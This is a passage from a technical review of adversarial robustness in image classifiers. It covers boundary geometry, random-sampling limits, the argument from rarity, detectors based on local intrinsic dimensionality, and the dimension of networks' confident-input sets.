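Repeated nearest-boundary search finds one direction for the first classifier. For the second, it finds all fifty normals, the most a linear classifier with 51 classes allows. In the ball, it continues until it has used all 3,072 dimensions.

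The gradient-aligned method GAAS finds (ε/r)² directions for the single flat boundary, which is 100 at a budget of ε = 10r. It also finds 100 for the second classifier if the loss compares the current class with only one rival. The usual loss compares the current class with all fifty rivals, so the gradient points midway between the normals of their boundaries. The boundary in that direction is √50·r, or about 7.1r, away, so the linear estimate guarantees only two directions.

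At the centre of the ball, the gradient of any smooth, symmetric score is zero, so GAAS has no gradient direction to align with. DeepFool also fails there, because it divides by the gradient's length. Suppose the lead is r² − ‖x‖² and the input is r/100 from the centre. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is about 50r, but the true distance is 0.99r.

| Measure | One flat boundary | Fifty flat boundaries | Ball |
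|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | r | r | r |
| Median distance along a random line | 82r | 22.5r | r |
| Typical distance in a random 31-dimensional subspace | 10r | 8r | r |
| Directions found by repeated search | 1 | 50 | 3,072 |
| Gradient-aligned directions at ε = 10r, one-rival loss | 100 | 100 | undefined |
| Random steps of length 10r that change the label | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1.4 million | all |

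A median of 22.5r along random lines could also come from a single flat boundary at a distance of 0.27r. The median depends on both how near the boundaries are and how many there are, so we need the distance to the nearest boundary to tell these apart.

### Susceptibility that random sampling misses

The last row of the table shows how easily random testing can miss a nearby boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a general limit. If a flat boundary is r away and we draw a perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius R ≥ r, the probability that it changes the label is at most

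½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For R = 10r and d = 3,072, the limit is about one in 10 million. It falls exponentially as d grows if the ratio R/r stays fixed.

By contrast, the total length of noise with a fixed size per pixel grows with √d. If a flat boundary is 0.1 away and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, about 16% of noisy copies cross the boundary in any number of dimensions. Random sampling can therefore find a nearby flat boundary if the noise is long enough.

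Sutton and colleagues also show how a classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise but still vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. They draw two classes from balls of radius 1 whose centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each a distance c from it. The balls overlap, but in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. For c = 0.1, d = 3,072 and uniformly filled balls, their theorem puts the error rate at no more than about one in 10 million. Most points are still only about 0.1 from the boundary, but a random perturbation of length 1 changes the predicted label only about once in 23,000 tries.

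The same model has universal perturbations. If a perturbation pushes one point at least 0.1 past the boundary, it also changes the label of another random point from that class with at least 96% probability.

In a second model, the two classes fill half-balls separated by a gap. When the gap is removed, random noise changes labels at a rate that does not vanish as d grows, and Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin between the data and the boundary hides the vulnerability. The rate does not vanish because the typical distance to the boundary and the noise's component towards it both shrink as 1/√d. With no gap and d = 3,072, noise of length 1 is about 82 times the median distance to the boundary, and about a quarter of noisy points cross it.

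Sutton and colleagues then tested small networks trained to separate pairs of classes, and two standard ImageNet networks. Their attack tries 256 step lengths, up to 5, along the loss gradient at the original image and records the shortest one that changes the label. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii up to ten times that length. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one random perturbation changed the label. For the first three datasets, the shares are medians over pairs of classes.

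| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet50) | ImageNet (VGG19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by the attack | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of these, fooled by noise at 2 times its length | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | about 0 | about 0 |
| At 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| At 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The results agree with the theorem in direction but not in size. If the boundaries were flat and the attack had found the nearest points, 2,000 samples at ten times the distance would succeed for at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they succeeded for 41%. The attack probably overestimated many distances, because it follows a single gradient. For one cat photograph, 83 of the 2,000 noisy copies changed label. If the boundary were flat, this would mean the nearest point was at about a third of the distance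 the attack found. Boundaries that bend around the images could also explain the difference.

Sutton and colleagues' samples cannot establish their inference that the boundary passes close to an image "only in one or a few specific adversarial directions". If each image had boundaries in fifty orthogonal directions, 2,000 samples at ten times the nearest distance would include a label change for only about 0.14% of images, so this test could hardly distinguish fifty directions from one. Repeated search did find fifty such directions on other CIFAR-10 networks.

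Adding noise during training did not remove the vulnerability. Across nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, noise of up to ±1 per colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) lowered the median test accuracy from 95.8% to 84.0%. The median share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded rose from 90.0% to 97.1%.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) estimates small probabilities with multi-level splitting instead of ordinary sampling. This method keeps the samples closest to changing the label, generates new samples from them and repeats. If each stage keeps one sample in ten, eight stages can estimate a probability of one in 100 million. The result is a statistical estimate, so finding no label change does not prove that none exists.

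### The argument from rarity

Some researchers argue that the distance to the nearest boundary overstates the risk. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Random changes to an input seldom alter its label.
2. Adversarial directions are therefore rare.
3. They therefore matter little in practice.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) makes a version of this argument, criticising adversarial training for overcompensating for rare events. In *PRoA*, Zhang et al. (2022) likewise say that verifying the worst case may be "unduly pessimistic" in realistic applications.

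The first step holds for small random changes but often fails for large ones. Random noise rarely changes a label at twice the length of a successful attack, but often does at √d times the distance to the nearest boundary. Ford and colleagues found that the nearest boundaries were about as close as would be expected from their networks' errors in Gaussian noise if the boundaries were flat. A defender of the argument can reply that noise this large is often plainly visible, while small random changes remain harmless.

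The second step is wrong because adversarial directions can be a small share of all directions even when many of them are orthogonal. The classifier with fifty flat boundaries has fifty orthogonal directions that reach the boundary at distance r, but only one in 1.4 million random steps of length 10r changes its label. The chance that a disturbance with no preferred direction changes the label depends only on this share.

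Rare errors can also be close to almost every input. For data spread evenly over a sphere, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error that depends on the error rate and holds for any model. For a given error rate, this distance is largest when the errors form a cap. In 3,072 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins only about 0.04 radii from the equator, and almost all points lie near the equator, so a model with a 1% error rate has an average distance of at most about 0.04 radii. Natural images do not fill a sphere evenly, so the result shows what is possible and does not estimate distances for real networks.

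The third step fails against an attacker who chooses the perturbation. The attacker follows the gradient instead of sampling, so the rarity of the direction hardly hinders them. In the two-ball model, Sutton and colleagues prove that the loss gradient points along the shortest path to the boundary.

The argument for a probabilistic measure is much stronger when no adversary chooses the perturbation. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes such a measure for non-adversarial settings. The measure limits the probability that two nearby inputs, drawn at random from the input distribution, violate the robustness condition. For a camera affected only by sensor noise, this probability is closer to the quantity of interest than the worst case is.

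Natural disturbances are not evenly spread over all directions, though. Blur and changes in lighting alter many pixels together, and Moosavi Dezfooli's experiment with frequency bands showed that boundaries can be unusually near along smooth changes. A low failure rate under independent pixel noise is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate in rain or glare. The failure rate has to be estimated from the disturbances that the system will meet.

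Training against the worst case can still make sense where the failure rate matters most. *PRBench* (2025) finds that adversarial training usually does better on both failure rate and worst-case robustness than methods designed to reduce the failure rate. Training to reduce the failure rate does not seem to bring worst-case robustness in the same way. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that an earlier method that trained on random perturbations improved robustness to random changes but left almost none in the worst case.

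### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Researchers sometimes call the number of orthogonal adversarial directions the "dimension" of an adversarial subspace. They also use "dimension" for other quantities, and the values are not comparable.

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how a cloud of points is arranged around one of them. In a D-dimensional cloud, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^D. From the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

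−k / (ln(r₁/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k)).

With neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, this gives about 3.3. The value depends on which points are in the sample and does not involve the decision boundary.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples by applying this estimate to a network's internal activations. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested the detector on stronger attacks. They varied the attacks' confidence setting, which controls how decisively the network must favour the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack at the lowest setting but only 40% at the highest. It caught 43% of low-confidence examples from one version of a related attack, EAD, although they had trained it on that attack.

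Training the detector on a mixture of confidence levels reduced its detection rate to below 45% for every attack. The detector also did poorly on examples computed on another network. Some of those results are hard to interpret because many of the transferred examples did not fool the target network. The result is clearer for the high-confidence EAD examples on MNIST, because the target network without the detector classified fewer than 2% of them correctly. The detector caught only about 31% of them.

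### The dimension of the set of confident inputs

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure what they call a network's perceptual manifold for a class, the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from an image of uniform random noise and following the gradient of the class probability until that probability passes 0.9.

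Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the samples along the principal axes of their covariance matrix, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio equals d when the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 when they vary in only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second estimate, based on each sample's two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images.

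Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread over so many dimensions passes close to every image, which would explain adversarial examples. They predict that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. To test this, they compared the dimension of each network's set with the network's robust accuracy for 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to a participation ratio of about 250 in the most robust networks. A smaller test on ImageNet showed the same trend.

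The relation is loose at the lower end. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. Another, with 71% robust accuracy, had ratios of 80 to 140 for deer, dogs and horses, and some samples from those classes were recognisable. Samples from the high-dimensional sets looked like noise.

The second prediction was that points would be farther from lower-dimensional sets. The average squared distance from random noise to a sample rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise. All of these are distances to a confident example of a chosen class, so they can be much longer than the distance to the nearest boundary.

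The starting noise makes both results harder to interpret. A million samples of pure uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to a noise image, the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variation. A short search alone therefore tends to produce a high dimension, and the two predictions are not independent tests. The results do show that such networks are confident about images very close to random noise.

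A set with a high participation ratio is also not necessarily large. A ball of any radius has a ratio of d. In all three constructed classifiers, the current class's region would have a ratio close to 3,072 if we limited it to a cube around the input, yet the median distance along a random line differs 82-fold between the classifiers. The ratio therefore cannot replace a distance or a count of directions.

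The correlation is still informative, but it does not establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, because Salvatore and colleagues did not train any network to have a smaller dimension. They left out networks that use gradient masking because sampling them would have taken much more computation. The search also failed for one class in each of two networks.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) estimates a similar dimension with random subspaces. Two flat subspaces usually meet when their dimensions add up to at least d, the dimension of the input space. If 20 is the smallest dimension at which a search within a randomly placed subspace finds images of a class, the set of those images has about 3,072 − 20 = 3,052 dimensions. Unlike the random subspaces used to measure robustness, these subspaces need not pass through a natural image, so the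 result describes the whole set rather than the region around one input.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparisons should use the same inputs for every measure and model, and all the models should classify those inputs correctly before any attack. Otherwise, a less accurate network can look more robust only because it has already misclassified the images nearest its boundaries. Paiton and colleagues chose 100 CIFAR-10 images that met both conditions.

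The norm and budget should also match, because the GAAS count for a flat boundary grows with the square of the budget.

Chosen and random subspaces should have equal dimension. With one flat boundary, the typical distance is about 7.8r in a random 50-dimensional subspace but 82r along a random line, so comparing fifty chosen directions with single random lines would exaggerate the advantage of choosing the directions by a factor of ten. The same pixel limits should also apply to both subspaces.

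For distances along random lines, the median is safer than the mean. It can also include failed searches if we count them as longer than every recorded distance, whereas dropping them biases the result downwards. Paiton and colleagues excluded sampled directions that reached the boundary only outside the pixel range, which left as few as 40% of the directions in some subspaces of their naturally trained network. With more than half of the distances missing, even the median would be unknown.

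Several random seeds are necessary both for drawing subspaces and for training networks. Drawing many subspaces for one network shows how much the measurement varies across subspaces, but not whether another training run would give the same result.

Finally, the optimiser must have converged. Doubling the number of steps or restarting from several points should not shorten the perturbations much, and the lengths in a repeated search should never decrease. These checks can miss a failure common to every run, so it helps to also test the method on classifiers whose answers are known. For a point r/100 from the centre of the ball, it should return a distance of 0.99r.
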